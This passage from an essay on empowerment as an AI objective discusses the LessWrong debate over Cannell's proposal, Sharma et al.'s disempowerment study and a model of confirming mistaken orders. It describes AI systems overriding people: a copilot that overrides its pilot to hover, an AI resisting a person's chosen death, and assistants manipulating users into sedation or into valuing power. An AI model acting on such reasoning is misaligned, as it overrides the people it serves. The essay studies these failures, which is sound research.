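A measure of general ability would also leave out losses that matter. A pianist locked in a cupboard keeps her general ability to play, and a wheelchair user at the top of a flight of steps keeps the general ability to move around. An assistant that protected only general ability would have no reason to open the cupboard or build a ramp. The sleeper and the prisoner both keep a general ability but lack the specific one, and they differ in how they lost it.

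### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, contrasts a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both may eat equally little, but Sen counts the fasting person as better off in an important respect because they could eat and have chosen not to. He suggests describing fasting itself as choosing not to eat when one has the option.

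Empowerment distinguishes choosing to go without something from being unable to have it, as long as the option stays open. Someone who fasts beside a full refrigerator can still reach the state of having eaten, unlike someone with no food. Empowerment fails to make this distinction when the choice itself closes the option for a while. A person who has taken a sleeping pill cannot change their mind for some hours, so their score drops even though they chose to take the pill.

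One remedy is to score the person's options just before the choice. Suppose that the person on the grid has a pill that takes effect at once, and that the final reading also shows whether they are awake. Within two steps they can be awake in any of 13 cells or asleep in any of five, which gives log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits. An assistant that locked the pill away would reduce their score to 3.70 bits. The designer could then keep the score at its earlier value for as long as the chosen incapacity lasts:

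score during a chosen incapacity = p × E(t₀),

where t₀ is the last moment at which the person could have chosen otherwise and p is their chance of recovering. For someone whom a stranger drugged without warning, the designer would use the ordinary score. The factor p is necessary because, without it, the assistant would have no reason to restore a sedated patient's oxygen supply.

Under this rule, the designer must also decide how to treat deaths that people choose, and no version of the formula shows which treatment is right. If the formula includes p, a person who chooses to die scores zero, and the assistant has a reason to stop them. If the designer leaves p out in these cases, the person keeps their earlier score forever, and the assistant is indifferent to whether they die.

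The formula also cannot establish that a choice was the person's own. An assistant that found sedated people easier to look after could talk someone into taking a sedative, and the formula would count this as a free choice.

### The dispute over "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"

The question of chosen losses came up in a long 2022 argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI only has to empower people and does not need a detailed model of human values. He reasons that more knowledge, wealth, health and influence make almost any long-term goal easier to achieve, so an assistant that increases these will serve people whatever they want.

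His essay describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that shows the risk. An assistant in a grid world tried to keep another agent's options open without knowing its goal. With a long planning horizon, the assistant moved out of the way so that the agent could enter a tunnel with a large reward at the end. With a short horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside it has few places to go.

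Several commenters objected that people often want fewer options. Stephen Zhao (in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*) mentions tourists who take a submarine trip and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. He argues that people want to be able to commit to a decision and its consequences, even when this leaves them fewer options. As evidence he cites *Assistance via Empowerment*, a study in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go.

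A commenter called JenniferRM put the objection in its most extreme form. She imagined living for 500 years, deciding that she had had enough and wanting to die, "probably with a ceremony and some art". She argued that an AI that maximised her empowerment would resist this, and would also resist any smaller reduction in her empowerment, because it would prefer the maximum to anything less. She thought the design had failed if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want.

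Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would aim for people to accumulate power and never use it. It would also have a reason to persuade people to want power for its own sake, or to alter them so that they do. Another commenter described a machine that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. That person would be in much the same position as the one in the hall of locked rooms.

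Cannell conceded that an agent optimising only for empowerment would always choose long-term power over a short-term pleasure such as an expensive meal, and said that this was why his title contains the word "almost". He proposed that the assistant either learn people's short-term values directly, which he thinks is much easier than learning their long-term ones, or discount the future at the rate people do.

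He contested the examples. He argued that much of what looks like using up power converts one kind of power into another. The submarine passenger, for example, comes home with knowledge and a story to tell. He attributed the copilot's hovering to a badly chosen setting and to a game too short to show the effect he had in mind. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years to live after the flight, landing would be the empowering choice. He replied to Steiner that an AI that empowers people has no incentive to change their long-term values, although it may have one to make them more patient, and that it would also give them power over itself.

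On suicide, he accepted that the AI would not want JenniferRM ever to give up. He added that a person whom the AI had already made very powerful might be able to ignore its wishes, and that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides because they would hardly affect the total. He also argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, so this result counts in favour of empowerment. He had in mind an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and he gave four reasons:

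- If a cosmic ray gave a contented man a brain tumour that made him suicidal, the man he was before would want someone to prevent it. Most suicidal people, Cannell believes, would rather end their suffering without dying if they could.
- Across all the possible versions of a person, those who want to live and those who want to die could both be satisfied if fewer of the suicidal versions came about in the first place.
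- Better foresight makes people care more about the distant future, and so more about staying alive.
- Most people do not want others to kill themselves, and such preferences would prevail once everyone's wishes were combined.

Zhao replied that several countries allow euthanasia, which he considers the moral choice in some situations. He also rejected the defence of the copilot, arguing that if the designer must tune the weight on empowerment to stop it from overriding people, then empowerment is not safe to maximise. He thinks a fixed time horizon doesn't help, because a short one makes the assistant short-sighted and a long one makes it hoard.

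Cannell's tumour case is a serious reason to doubt some decisions to die, but it has little bearing on a nap or a requested anaesthetic, where the person will be awake and able to reconsider within hours. For those he relies on the learned model of short-term values, so something other than empowerment decides whether an assistant lets people sleep in. Zhao is also right about the copilot. It worked at a setting where the goal of landing mattered enough to outweigh the pilot's loss of options, and a pure empowerment maximiser has no such goal.

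### Disempowerment as distorted judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It defines the loss of power without counting options. By its definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

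They mostly measured the potential for these effects, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common, for unclear reasons. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and some who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it.

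Sharma and colleagues say their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". By this definition, a prisoner or a seriously ill patient can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. Adults can also hand authority to someone else without being disempowered, as long as doing so does not distort their beliefs, judgements or actions.

Under this definition, choosing to sleep is not a loss, and neither is having an anaesthetic that the patient understands and wants. A patient who accepts the same anaesthetic because an assistant lied about its risks is disempowered even while still awake and with every option available. Secret sedation is also a loss, because the victim may wake with a false idea of what happened and because the definition covers actions that others take on a person's behalf.

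The definition gives odd results for people who are not making judgements. Taken literally, it counts someone who dreams that they are in Paris as disempowered until they wake, because they have an inaccurate belief about reality. It does not count a dead person as disempowered, because they have no inaccurate beliefs and take no actions. An assistant that minimised only disempowerment in this sense would therefore have no reason to keep anyone alive. The definition could instead supply the test that the rule about chosen incapacity lacks, by exempting a loss only if the person chose it with accurate beliefs and in line with their own values.

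A person's approval is a poor substitute for that test. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. An assistant that took any request as proof of a free choice would therefore sometimes be wrong in the very cases where the test matters.

### Mistaken orders and drunken ones

Heitzig and Potham analyse one simple way of checking an order. A person wants a robot to do either A or B, and each time they answer, they pick the wrong one by mistake with probability ε. The robot commits itself to acting once the person has given the same answer k times in a row. If the answers differ, they start again. Asking more often catches more mistakes, but it delays the result and gives the person more chances to contradict a correct order. With a discount γ per answer, the robot chooses the k that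 maximises the person's capability

γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)).

Their example uses ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, for which the best k is 2, so the robot asks for confirmation once. The table extends the calculation to other error rates.

| Chance of a mistake per answer | Best number of matching answers | Wrong action if the robot obeys at once | Wrong action with the best number |
|---|---|---|---|
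| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 2 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 3 | 30% | 7% |
| 48% | 2 | 48% | 46% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The robot asks more questions as the person becomes less reliable, until the answers are close to random and more questions would only cause delay. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot has another reason to wait if the action is irreversible, because the person can still decide in the meantime. But it always obeys eventually, since otherwise the person could not get what they want. They argue that a robot that maximises channel capacity ignores human mistakes and has no reason to ask.

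The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which is reasonable for slips of the tongue or finger but not when the person is drunk or confused. Someone in that state who decides to sell their house may confirm it three times with conviction. If 30% of a drunk person's orders are mistakes that they would repeat every time, then 30% of the robot's actions will be wrong however often it asks for confirmation.

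In that case waiting is better. Suppose the person will be sober in six hours and will then make a mistake only 1% of the time. With the same hourly discount, waiting gives a capability of 0.99⁶ × 0.98 = 0.92, whereas obeying at once gives 0.69. Waiting suits orders that the person cannot undo and that will be just as useful later, such as the sale of the house, but not an order for a taxi home, which would be useless in the morning.

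The choice to drink and the choices made while drunk therefore need separate treatment. If the person was sober when they opened the bottle, the rule about chosen incapacity covers the options they lose that evening, but not the sale of the house, because they were no longer thinking clearly when they sold it. Likewise, a patient may agree to an operation and then, half awake, try to pull out their drip. Restraining their hand limits what they can do for a few minutes, but it follows the decision they made when they could think clearly.
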